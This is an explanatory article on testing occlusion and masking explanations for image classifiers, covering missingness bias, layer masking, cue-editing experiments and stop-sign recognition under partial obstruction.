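Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares, 16 pixels wide, and blacked out more and more of them. ResNet-50's labels soon changed, even when they covered the seemingly least relevant squares first. When they covered a random half of each photograph, its predictions shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one masked photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which the scattered black squares do resemble. Once a quarter of the image was covered, most of the new labels had little to do with the photograph. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

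Researchers compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that records the square's content and position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can leave out those for the covered squares instead of choosing a fill value. ViT-S usually kept its original label even with large parts of the image gone, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked photographs that transformers label correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

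Other fills didn't remove the bias. The mean colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel all gave much the same results. Blur reduced the bias, perhaps because it hides less. Squares from 14 to 56 pixels wide all produced the bias, but it was weaker for very large ones. Blacking out pixels affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, so part of the difference comes from the type of network and not from leaving out tokens.

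Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red, and compared the most important squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did. On the same stop sign, LIME might highlight the letters with a black fill and the pole with a white one.

The scattered squares are close to a worst case because they form a pattern that resembles objects named by some of ImageNet's labels. In a different test, Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes and checked whether the labels for the other objects changed. The labels changed more for a ResNet-50 with blacked-out pixels than for a ViT-S with missing tokens, so the difference isn't confined to crossword-like masks. This test is harder to interpret because the ResNet-50 may have been using the people as a cue for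 nearby objects, in which case some of the changes came from losing that cue.

Retraining gives better evidence for missingness bias. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out at random. When they masked the test photographs, the new network kept its labels far more often than the original had. The masks removed the same content for both networks, so lost information can't explain all of the original network's label changes. The new network may also have learned to use cues from more of the image, which would explain some of the improvement.

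### Masking inside the network

By 2023, Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking could reduce the bias in a convolutional network without retraining it. The method applies the mask at every layer as well as to the image. Before each layer of filters, the program extends the visible part a short way into the covered area, giving each new cell the average of its visible neighbours, to prevent a sharp edge that would activate the network's edge-sensitive filters. It also updates the mask, keeping any output that depends on at least one visible value and discarding the rest. Near the end of the network, where ResNet-50 averages over the whole grid, the program rescales the average to make up for the covered cells.

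With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that its highest-scoring label was correct for more than 70% of the photographs, with up to half of each image removed in 16-pixel squares. For comparison, the ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues averaged 75.9% on whole photographs. Balasubramanian and Feizi also plotted accuracy against the share of squares removed and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means that accuracy survives longer:

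| Fill | Random order | Most important squares first | Least important squares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When the removed squares were filled with black or grey, removing squares at random lowered accuracy more than removing the most important ones first. The reverse should happen if only the missing content mattered. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the important squares tend to form one solid block, while random squares look like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most important squares first lowered accuracy more, as expected. This suggests that the bias is a bigger problem for LIME, which covers many scattered parts, than for a single sliding patch.

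They also tested whether a mask's shape lets the network identify the hidden object. They covered the object in each photograph with a mask that matched its outline, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour but not the object's shape. It also exposes parts of the object, so accuracy should be much higher than with the intact mask. For sunglasses and obelisks, this difference in accuracy was much smaller with black and grey masks than with layer masking, which indicates that the network was using the mask's shape. Colour may have contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

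The fill can also push the label away from the right answer. With black masks, ResNet-50 often labelled the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse, so a researcher could overestimate how much the network relied on the covered bird. Training with grey patches made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to a grey fill, but for some labels, including sunglasses, it still appeared to use the mask's shape. A developer whose stop-sign classifier was trained this way should therefore still avoid octagonal masks.

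A newer method switches off parts of the network instead of replacing pixels. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a version for convolutional networks called ConvAD. At each layer, the program calculates what fraction of the inputs to each internal value comes from the visible part of the image, and sets the value to zero if that fraction is at or below a chosen threshold. Chanchal and colleagues prove that adding ConvAD doesn't change the network's output when nothing is covered, and say that layer masking doesn't guarantee this.

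The separation isn't perfect, because a filter at the edge of the mask takes in pixels from both sides. Chanchal and colleagues set the threshold to zero, which keeps these mixed values, so a little of the covered content can leak through. This could matter on a small sign, where only a few pixels separate the letters from the rim. The method also requires access to the network's internals, and the published version doesn't work on transformers.

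Chanchal and colleagues used ReX, the tool for finding sufficient sets of pixels, on three convolutional networks and 150 photographs from each of three collections. They pasted each sufficient set onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 other photographs, and counted how often the network still gave the original label. They report that ConvAD's sets did 30–40% better on average than those from other methods, and transferred up to 22% better to other networks. No single fill value was best for every network and collection. When the backgrounds were other photographs, the networks kept only about 20% of the original labels at the strictest setting, even with ConvAD.

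Part of ConvAD's advantage may come from the size of its sets. When the sets had to reach 90% of the original score on ImageNet photographs, they took up these shares of the image:

| Network | ConvAD | Largest set with an ordinary fill |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 26.7% | 18.5% |
| RegNetY-12GF | 15.9% | 10.2% |

A larger piece of a photograph should keep its classification on a new background more often. ConvAD's advantage was also largest on EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY-12GF, where its sets were larger than the others by the widest margins. Pasting a set onto a plain background is also a way of filling the covered area, so the test has the same problem the method was designed to solve.

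The experiment shows how strongly the fill affects which pixels a tool reports. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the pixel sets from different ordinary fills overlapped by 0.56 to 0.78. Their greatest overlap with ConvAD's sets was between 0.2 and 0.47, depending on the network and image collection. In a photograph of a platypus, only ConvAD's set included any of the animal. Including the animal makes the set easier for people to accept, but the pixels a network uses can lie outside the object.

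### Testing a map when nobody knows the true cues

An explanation is faithful if it shows which cues the classifier depends on. Researchers can't check this directly for a stop-sign classifier because they don't yet know which cues it uses, so they have developed indirect tests.

**Deletion and insertion curves.** These tests remove or restore pixels in the order given by a map and record the classifier's score. They take little compute and don't require knowing the true cues, but they are themselves masking experiments, so their results depend on the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues sensibly use a constant value for deletion, because blurring small regions hardly lowers the score, and a blurred canvas for insertion, because restoring pixels onto a plain one creates misleading shapes.

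Missingness bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the squares that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, and its labels changed at about the same rate as when they removed squares at random. LIME maps made for a different network worked just as well, and masks learned with Fong and Vedaldi's method did no better than random ones. For ViT-S, with tokens left out, following the network's own LIME map changed the labels fastest, as it should. A random map is therefore worth including in any deletion test. If the map under test doesn't beat it, either the map is poor or the test can't separate good maps from bad ones.

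A better mask can improve the maps themselves. Balasubramanian and Feizi made LIME maps for 512 photographs with different fills, then greyed out the 20 most important squares in each map. ResNet-50's accuracy was still 70% with the maps made using black and 61% with those made using grey, but it fell to 33% with those made using layer masking, so the squares picked out with layer masking mattered more.

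**Remove and retrain.** *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, which makes masked images familiar to the network. A program uses the method being tested to rank the pixels in every training and test picture by estimated importance, then replaces the top 10%, say, with a constant colour. The researcher trains a new copy of the network on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. If accuracy falls a long way, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. The researcher repeats this for larger shares of pixels and for each method, training five times in each case.

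On the small images of CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that three popular methods did badly on ROAR, as accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and Fong and colleagues' fixed-area masks, which both produce smooth maps, were among the best. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to a similar level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later identified a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps, so a good ROAR result may partly reflect smoothness rather than faithfulness.

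The training also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, a total of 120 runs, and did not do this on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a new network, which may use different cues from the original. Suppose a stop-sign classifier relies entirely on the letters, and a faithful map highlights them. Once the letters are removed from every training picture, the new network can learn to use the rim and be just as accurate, so ROAR would score the faithful map poorly. The 2018 paper acknowledges that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. This limitation is serious for stop signs, which are designed with redundant cues.

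A researcher can also train a network to respond to a planted cue, so that the cue's location is known. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues inserted small pictures into 1 in every 3,000 training photographs and changed those photographs' labels. After two more rounds of training, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made ResNet-50 answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The success rates for the four inserted pictures ranged from 92% to 98%. Casper and colleagues softened the pictures' edges so that the network wouldn't learn to respond only to a sharp border.

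They then made maps for 100 photographs containing a trigger and measured how closely each map matched the trigger's true location. They tested 16 methods on two networks and compared them with a simple edge detector. The sliding patch was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though LIME and sampled Shapley values beat it modestly on average. This is good evidence for the sliding patch, the oldest and simplest method, at least for cues of this kind.

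The triggers were compact, easy to see and strong enough to decide the label almost by themselves, which is rarely true of natural cues. Casper and colleagues note that the sliding patch is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. A stop sign can have all three. A developer could plant a yellow sticker in the training pictures and check that the map highlights it. If it doesn't, the developer should not trust the map for anything subtler. Even if it does, the map might not correctly divide the credit between the word and the outline.

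### The masked score is still a fact about the classifier

Someone defending masking can reply that a masked image's score is a fact about the classifier, whatever fills the covered area. Classifier A does give 0.31 to the photograph with a grey rectangle over the letters, however strange that image is.

The reply is sound, and it is enough for some purposes. One is finding out how the classifier would score this photograph with this particular covering, which matters if something similar could appear on a real sign. Another is comparing two classifiers fairly on the same masked images. A third is supporting the claim that certain pixels are enough for the label on a black background, as long as the claim specifies the background.

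Measuring how much of the clean photograph's 0.97 score depends on the letters requires comparing it with an image in which the letters are absent. The sign could be blank and red, the letters could be an unreadable smear, or there could be no sign at all. The classifier may score each of these differently, and none is the uniquely correct comparison, so a developer has to decide which absence is of interest before choosing a fill. The lack of a single correct comparison is a strong objection to a map labelled only "importance", but a much weaker one to a map labelled "drop in score when a grey 32-pixel square covers this place".

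### A short routine for checking a result

A developer can guard against most of these problems with a few extra runs:

1. Cover the part of interest with several fills, including one that matches the surrounding colour.
2. With each fill, cover an equal area somewhere else as a control.
3. Repeat both steps with smaller and larger patches.

The control should be on a similar surface. A grey rectangle on the road doesn't create a pale bar on a red sign, so it can't show how the classifier reacts to one. For the letters, a better control is to cut the rectangle in half lengthwise and put one strip above the word and the other below it. Invented results for classifier A, which gives the uncovered sign 0.97, could look like this:

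| Fill | Score, letters covered | Score, control strips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Black | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| The sign's own red | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Blur | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

With every fill, covering the letters lowers the score much more than covering the strips, so the classifier's reaction to the fill can't explain most of the drop. Black lowers the score considerably even on plain red, so it is a poor choice for this classifier. Blur has the smallest effect on the letters, probably because they are still partly legible. The differences between the drops for letters and strips are only rough estimates of what the letters contribute, because the effects of the fill and the missing content may not simply add together.

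If covering the letters had lowered the score only when the fill was black, or if the control strips had lowered it just as much, the developer would have had no good evidence that the letters matter. For a whole occlusion map, the developer can put control patches at twenty or more random positions and ignore any drop that is no larger than the drops these patches cause.

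## Telling colour, shape, lettering and surroundings apart

An occlusion map that passes these checks still shows only which parts of the image affect the score, and a patch over the middle of a stop sign removes lettering, redness and texture together. To find out which of them mattered, a researcher has to edit the sign instead of covering it, changing one cue and leaving the others in place.

### One region, two cues

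Suppose a classifier, C, scores one clear photograph of a stop sign. A researcher repaints the face blue, paints over the letters in the colour of the face, or does both. For comparison, the researcher also covers the letters of the original sign with a grey patch.

| Version of the sign | Stop-sign score |
|---|---|
| Red with STOP | 0.97 |
| Red and blank | 0.90 |
| Blue with STOP | 0.40 |
| Blue and blank | 0.05 |
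| Red with a grey patch over the letters | 0.35 |

Covering the word with the grey patch lowers classifier C's score by 0.62, but erasing the letters and keeping the red lowers it by only 0.07. The other 0.55 comes from replacing red with grey, which removes some of the colour and adds a pale bar with straight edges. A patch in a slightly different red would add the edges but keep most of the colour, which would help separate the two effects. An occlusion map made with the grey patch would be brightest over the word, so most readers would mistake the effect of the grey for reliance on the lettering.

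Classifier A scored similarly, 0.31, with a grey patch over the letters, but still scored only 0.38 when the patch was the sign's own red. The two classifiers could have nearly identical occlusion maps, even though A depends heavily on the white letters and C hardly does while the sign is red.

### Average effects and the interaction

The first four rows of the table combine two colours with two states of the lettering, a layout that statisticians call a factorial design. It gives two measurements of each cue. Red instead of blue adds 0.57 when the word is present and 0.85 when it is absent. The word adds 0.07 on red and 0.35 on blue. The average effects are

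colour: (0.57 + 0.85) ÷ 2 = 0.71

lettering: (0.07 + 0.35) ÷ 2 = 0.21.

These are Shapley values with cues as the players instead of regions. They add up to 0.92, the difference between classifier C's scores for the original sign and the blank blue one. On average, colour contributes more than three times as much to the score as lettering does, whereas the grey patch result suggested that lettering mattered more.

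The interaction is the word's effect on red minus its effect on blue, 0.07 − 0.35 = −0.28, though some textbooks halve this number. It is negative partly because the two cues can replace each other, so the word adds less when the colour already supports the label. The scale also contributes, since a score of 0.90 can't rise by another 0.35. In log-odds, the word adds 1.3 on red and 2.5 on blue, so its effect on blue is about twice its effect on red, rather than five times. As with regions, it is best to publish all four scores alongside the averages.

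The figure of 0.71 also comes from comparing red with blue, not red with no colour. Several German signs, including "keep right", are white on blue, so repainting a stop sign blue may add evidence for another label as well as remove evidence for "stop sign". A grey or green face would give a different figure, so any report of the result should name both colours.

A full test of colour, lettering, outline and surroundings, with two states each, needs 2⁴ = 16 versions of each photograph. For 200 photographs, that makes 3,200 pictures. The classifier can score them in 16 seconds, at five milliseconds each, but producing convincing pictures takes much longer.

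### An edit for each cue

Every edit changes something besides the cue of interest, and it helps to list these side effects in advance:

| Edit | What it tests | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Recolour the face | Colour | Contrast with the letters; likeness to another sign |
| Erase the word | Any lettering | Amount of white; surface grain under the letters |
| Replace the word | This particular word | Width and spacing of the white strokes |
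| Change the outline | The octagon | Amount of red; likeness to another sign |
| Move the sign to another background | Surroundings | Lighting, sharpness and the edge around the sign |
| Remove the whole sign | Whether the surroundings are enough | Traces of the sign; new scenery in its place |

Recolouring a sign can easily change its brightness by accident. A common formula for the brightness of a pixel is 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue. A red sign face with the values (200, 0, 0) has a brightness of 60. Swapping red and blue gives (0, 0, 200), which has a brightness of 22, so the white letters stand out more than before. A lighter blue, (43, 43, 200), restores the original brightness. Converting the whole photograph to greyscale avoids choosing a new colour, but it removes the green of the trees and the blue of the sky as well.

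Erasing the word STOP also removes the white marks from the sign's face, so a change in the classifier's score could come from losing either one. Replacing STOP with SPOT keeps the same letters and almost the same amount of white, so a classifier that gives both versions the same score isn't using the word itself as a cue.

A circle is better than a square for testing whether the classifier uses the octagonal outline, because it changes the amount of red less. Trimming the octagon to a circle of the same width removes about 5% of its area, whereas filling it out to a square adds about 21%. But a red circle resembles a "no entry" sign, so the researcher should also record the classifier's score for that label.

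Moving a sign to a different background can leave a visible seam or mismatched lighting, such as bright sunlight on a sign in a rainy street. To allow for this, the researcher can paste the sign into two new photographs, one of a similar junction and one of a straight road. Both have the seam, so the difference between their scores is better evidence of the junction's effect. Removing the whole sign tests whether the surroundings alone are enough to produce the label. The researcher then has to fill the gap with new scenery, which carries the same risks as generated fill.

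As a control for any of these edits, the researcher repeats the procedure without changing the cue. This means repainting the face in its original red, erasing STOP and writing it again, or cutting the sign out and putting it back. If the score still falls, the classifier is reacting to marks left by the editing.

The reverse edit adds a sign to an empty scene. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, did this with an image-editing model to test a network that plans a car's path directly from a camera image. They kept the car's recorded motion and intended route the same, so only the picture differed. In the example they show, the network chose a shorter path after they inserted a stop sign. They warn that imperfect edits may distort the results, since the editing model may change more than the researcher asked for.

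A researcher can also draw signs that don't exist on roads, such as a blue diamond with the word STOP. Dankworth and colleagues generated artificial signs to train their separate outputs for shape, colour and symbol. Artificial signs make it easy to vary one cue at a time, but the results may not carry over to photographs.

A program can also choose the edit. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts that people can name to guide a search for a small, realistic change that flips the prediction. For a stop sign, the search might find that fading the red is enough. But the method builds the classifier into the image generator, so it explains that classifier, not one a carmaker already uses.

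### Tests on altered stop signs

Only a few published experiments have altered stop signs in these ways, and none is a full factorial test. In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on European pictures with labels for traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and speed limits. It detected a stop sign with more than 80% confidence both in a green octagon bearing the word STOP and in red octagons with the letters KFC. Its confidence in stop signs fell as the researchers reduced the red in the picture.

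The green sign shows that this detector doesn't need red when the octagon and the word are both present. It also doesn't need the word when the octagon and red are present, as the KFC signs show. Riya and colleagues take the green sign as evidence that shape is a core feature. That may be right, but the green sign also had the word on it, which could explain the result. Testing a blank green octagon would have helped to separate the two explanations.

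The evidence is also limited, since Riya and colleagues show one green sign and two KFC signs, and their test set contained only nine stop signs. Their model had four labels to choose from, and a red octagon resembles a stop sign more than anything else on that list, whatever is written on it. A model that also had to recognise "no entry" signs might depend more on the lettering.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared a detector with 100 people on generated pictures that lacked one or more features of a stop sign. When only the text was missing, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures and the detector in 82%. These were the people's lowest rate for any single missing feature and the detector's highest. Without the octagonal shape, the rates were 35% and 62%. The results suggest that people depend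 most on the word and the detector least, but they are weak evidence of how a detector treats ordinary signs, because the researchers had optimised the pictures to trigger detectors. The detector still reported a stop sign in 54% of the pictures that lacked all the features studied.

Commercial systems may treat colour differently. According to *MobilBye* (2019), a Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance camera recognised every wrongly coloured sign in a small test, including a speed-limit sign in black and white. The paper concludes that the camera uses only a sign's shape. Recolouring alone can't establish that, because a recoloured speed-limit sign still has its number, which the camera could also be using.

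### Symbols and greyscale in older studies

A much larger experiment changed only the pictogram, the small symbol on the face of a sign. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) tested whether a network trained on one country's designs could recognise another's. They took 14 photographs of Austrian motorway signs and replaced the pictograms with current Austrian, proposed Austrian or German designs. They used 24 types of warning and prohibition sign, but not the stop sign.

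The experiment isolates the symbol well. Within each set, Maletzky and colleagues' pictures differed only in their pictograms, even after blur, noise or rain was added, and the individual streaks of rain were the same. They generated 756,000 pictures and trained 108 networks. The type of network they discuss most was about 99% accurate on the designs it had been trained on, and between 75% and 84% accurate on the others. Colour, outline and background were the same in both cases, so the new symbols must have caused the drop.

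A few types of sign accounted for many of the errors. Networks trained on German designs recognised the current Austrian "truck trailer" sign only 1.13% of the time, and usually labelled it "truck". The German symbol shows the whole truck, while the Austrian one shows only part of it. A person who knows one sign would probably understand the other, but a network trained to separate 24 labels may rely on a detail missing from the other country's version.

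Maletzky and colleagues also made relevance maps, which divide a network's score among the pixels by working backwards through its layers. For the "wrong-way driver" sign, the maps showed no relevance for the car at the top and almost none for the arrow. The two cars at the bottom were apparently enough to distinguish the sign from the other 23. The outlines of most signs also had little relevance, which is unsurprising because many labels shared each outline.

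They caution that such maps only illustrate which parts of an image matter to a network, and that confirming why it fails would take further experiments. One such experiment would be to erase the top car. If the label stayed the same, the network would not need that car, whatever the map showed. The result would still depend on the list of labels, because adding a sign with the same two cars at the bottom would force the network to use something else. Unlike the circles and triangles in this study, the octagon appears on only one sign, so a stop-sign classifier has more reason to use the outline.

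The best-known result on colour is older and harder to interpret. After the first round of the German competition, Sermanet and LeCun switched from colour to greyscale pictures and enlarged their network at the same time. Their accuracy rose from 98.97% to 99.17%, or roughly 25 fewer mistakes on the test set. They reported only the smaller network with colour and the larger one without it, so the larger network might have done even better with colour.

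Even together, the four results would show only how much colour helps in training. To find out whether a network trained in colour depends on red, a researcher has to test that network on recoloured pictures.

### Texture and shape on a road sign

Researchers have argued for years about whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. In an influential 2019 experiment, Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that ImageNet networks usually classified the images by texture. If this held for road signs, the octagon might matter much less to a classifier than the writers of road-sign manuals intended.

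Later work casts doubt on the experiment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that traces of shape remained in the supposed texture, and that many of the combined pictures were hard even for people to recognise. The usual summary, "shape bias", is also misleading. It is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue, so a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. When all of ImageNet's labels were allowed, networks named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average, so most of their answers matched neither.

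Burgert and colleagues avoided the forced choice by weakening one cue at a time, which is closer to the edits for a stop sign. They measured how much of its original accuracy a standard ResNet-50 kept on 16 kinds of everyday object:

| Change to the picture | Accuracy kept, ResNet-50 | Accuracy kept, people |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to greyscale | 92% | 100% |
| Texture smoothed away | 80% | 98% |
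| Cut into 9 tiles and shuffled | 83% | 97% |
| Cut into 36 tiles and shuffled | 28% | 76% |

The large drop in the last row suggests that the network relied mainly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts. A ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% of its accuracy on the same pictures, so this reliance depends on training as well as design. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that none of their changes isolates a cue perfectly. Shuffling, for instance, adds a grid of artificial edges.

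A clean stop sign has very little texture, so for signs it is more useful to distinguish local from global shape. A network could recognise the whole octagon, or respond to a single corner and a few letter strokes. The shuffling test can't distinguish lettering from outline, because both consist of contours. On a 224-pixel picture, the 36 tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so they would cut through a large sign's 50-pixel letters as well as its rim. Changing the outline and the word separately is a better test.

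The greyscale figure may not apply to signs either. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs did, so reliance on a cue varies with the task. Colour may matter more for recognising stop signs, which are red by regulation, than for recognising objects such as chairs, which can be any colour.

### Vision-language models

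Vision-language models, which process pictures together with text, may weigh the cues differently because they learn to read. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, on 495,000 pictures of colour names written in other colours. For 81.1% of the pictures, CLIP chose the colour that the word named, such as green when "green" was written in red. Such a model might still classify a blue sign reading STOP as a stop sign, but not a red octagon reading GO.

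In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), the Qwen models recognised signs in artificial street scenes almost equally well at all distances up to 30 metres. The paper suggests that these models are good at reading text, which may also explain this result. Erasing the text from the same signs would test this explanation.

However, a model that can read may still answer from what it expects rather than what the image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on pictures of animals with one leg too many or too few, and the models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time. A simple classifier attached to the part of the models that processes images recovered the number with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was present but the answers didn't reflect it. *CounterCount* (2026) found the same pattern with ears, wheels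 and legs. The models did nearly as well as people on normal pictures but much worse on altered ones, where people were still close to perfect.

This complicates the test with SPOT. If a vision-language model outputs STOP for a red octagon lettered SPOT, it may have misread the letters or filled in the usual word. The researcher can check by putting the same letters on a plain white board. If the model outputs SPOT for the board but STOP for the octagon, the shape and colour have changed its reading.

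None of these four experiments altered a stop sign, so they only suggest what to test. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) offers a suitable design, a collection of everyday objects recoloured to contradict what people know about them. Adding blue and green stop signs, with and without the word, would give the same four combinations as the table for classifier C.

### When the surroundings are a fair cue

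Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues note in *Man vs. Computer* that people can identify signs from tightly cropped pictures, without the rest of the scene. A classifier may still reasonably use a junction as evidence of a stop sign, depending on whether that cue remains reliable where the vehicle drives and what happens when it conflicts with the sign itself.

The surroundings can help distinguish a stop sign from other red objects. Suppose a distant red blur is equally likely to be a stop sign or something else, such as an advertisement. Suppose also that 90% of stop signs have a junction behind them, but only 30% of the other objects do. Seeing a junction multiplies the odds of a stop sign by 90 ÷ 30 = 3, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.75. Seeing no junction multiplies the odds by 10 ÷ 70, or one seventh, which lowers the probability to about 0.13.

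The same cue is dangerous when a stop sign stands somewhere unusual, such as at roadworks on a straight road. A classifier that weighs the evidence correctly would still recognise a clear sign there. If the sign's face alone gives odds of 999 to 1, the missing junction reduces them to about 143 to 1, which is still a probability of 0.993. A large fall in the score for a clear, close sign would therefore mean that the classifier gives the surroundings too much weight, though a large fall might be reasonable if the sign were blurred.

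Two edits test whether the classifier relies on the sign or its surroundings. In the first, the researcher pastes a clear sign from a junction onto a straight road. In the second, the researcher removes the sign from the junction. If the classifier relies on the sign, the score should stay high in the first picture and be low in the second. Repeating the first edit with smaller and blurrier signs shows how small or blurry a sign must be before the surroundings begin to decide the label.

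Other cues are accidents of the training data, with no real connection to the sign. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a small coloured rectangle, specific to each label, into pictures from the German benchmark. They trained five kinds of network on these pictures and tested them on the originals using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed signs and false reports. A vision transformer scored 0.132, compared with 0.917 when trained without the rectangles. A convolutional network called M3 scored 0.989, about the same as when trained without them. The rectangles were equally easy for both networks to use, so a developer can't tell from the training pictures alone whether a network depends on such a cue.

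Ignoring the surroundings can also be a mistake. The detector that Riya and colleagues tested assigned high confidence to traffic signs printed on people's clothing. They consider this a weakness, because a sign on a shirt doesn't apply to traffic. But a detector that dismissed every sign close to a person would miss a real stop sign held up by a road worker.

Whether the detector was wrong about the shirt depends on what the label means. If "stop sign" means any picture of one, the detector was right, and another part of the vehicle has to work out whether the sign applies. If it means a sign that drivers must obey, the classifier also has to judge the surroundings, and a score that doesn't depend on them at all is a fault. A developer has to settle this before deciding whether a drop in the score on a new background is good or bad.

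## Stop signs that are partly hidden on the road

Papers use "occlusion" both for masks that researchers add to images and for natural obstructions such as a branch or a parked van, so findings about one are easily mistaken for findings about the other. A researcher masks the letters of a stop sign to learn whether the classifier uses them, and chooses the mask's position, size and fill value. A branch across the same letters is a hazard, and the question is whether a car will still recognise the sign. Nobody chose the branch's position, size or colour to make the result easy to interpret. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists partial occlusion among the conditions under which ordinary sign-recognition systems remain limited.

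### From a mask to a branch

The masking results support some predictions about signs hidden by branches. Covering the letters lowered classifier A's score far more than the control masks did, so a branch that hides the whole word will probably lower it a lot too. Classifier B recognised the sign without the letters, so the same branch should affect B's score much less.

Such predictions are most reliable when the object hides the same part of the sign as the mask did, but real objects rarely match the masks. A van parked to the left of a sign might hide the letters S and T and four of the octagon's eight corners. Classifier B's table has scores for the whole word and the whole rim, but none for half of each. B might recognise the sign from the two remaining halves together, or it might need the whole word or the whole rim. Finding out would require testing B with a mask that covers the same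 area as the van.

The fraction of the sign that is hidden also doesn't determine which cues remain visible. On a sign with Maryland's proportions and the word in the middle, a car roof that covers the bottom third of the height hides about 30% of the face and none of the letters, while a branch that covers the middle third hides about 40% and the entire word.

A real object covering a sign also adds its own appearance to the image, as a fill value does. Leaves add green and many small edges, and an ambulance adds lettering and colours. Even if the letters on the sign are sufficient for the classifier on a black background, they may not be enough among leaves, because adding content to an image can lower the classifier's score. A researcher can test this by pasting a cut-out of a real branch over the sign, then replacing it with plain patches of exactly the same outline, each with a different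 fill. If the branch lowers the score much further than the patches do, its appearance is part of the problem.

Distance also makes the prediction less reliable. A classifier that uses the word at 10 metres may have only the colour to use at 60, so a branch that hides most of the red could be harmless close up but a serious problem further away.

Working backwards from a missed sign to the cue the classifier uses is even less reliable. A branch usually hides some of the letters, some of the red and some of the rim at once, and any of these losses could have caused the miss.

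### How early the sign has to be recognised

A hidden sign is dangerous if the car recognises it too late to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a test around this idea at NIST, the American standards institute. They calculate the stopping distance as the sum of two parts:

reaction distance = s × r ÷ 3.6

braking distance = s² ÷ (250 × f)

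Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction coefficient, which measures the grip between the tyres and the road. The distances are in metres. At 30 mph, or 48.29 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car travels 13.4 metres before it starts braking and 12.4 metres while braking, or about 25.8 metres in total. The study uses a fixed value of 25.55 metres in its simulations.

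The formula assumes that the car uses all the available grip, which on dry asphalt means slowing by about 7 metres per second every second. Most passengers would call that an emergency stop, so the paper's description of it as comfortable seems generous. At a gentler 3 metres per second every second, the car would need about 43 metres, so a car that only just meets the study's standard may still have to brake very hard.

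The test used five object detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR), all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each image, the program changes any detector's "stop sign" score below 0.20 to zero, then averages the five scores. This average, the mean confidence, has to reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and stay at least that high as the car gets closer.

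This standard is demanding because at least four of the five detectors have to find the sign. If one detector's score counts as zero, the other four have to average 0.94, and if two count as zero, the mean can't reach 0.75. A sign can therefore fail the test even when some detectors find it. The mean can also be zero when the detectors found some trace of a sign, since five scores of 0.19 would give zero. Vassilev and colleagues chose the high threshold to limit false alarms, and say that it suits their scenario but isn't a universal safety benchmark.

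### The parked ambulance and other simulated hazards

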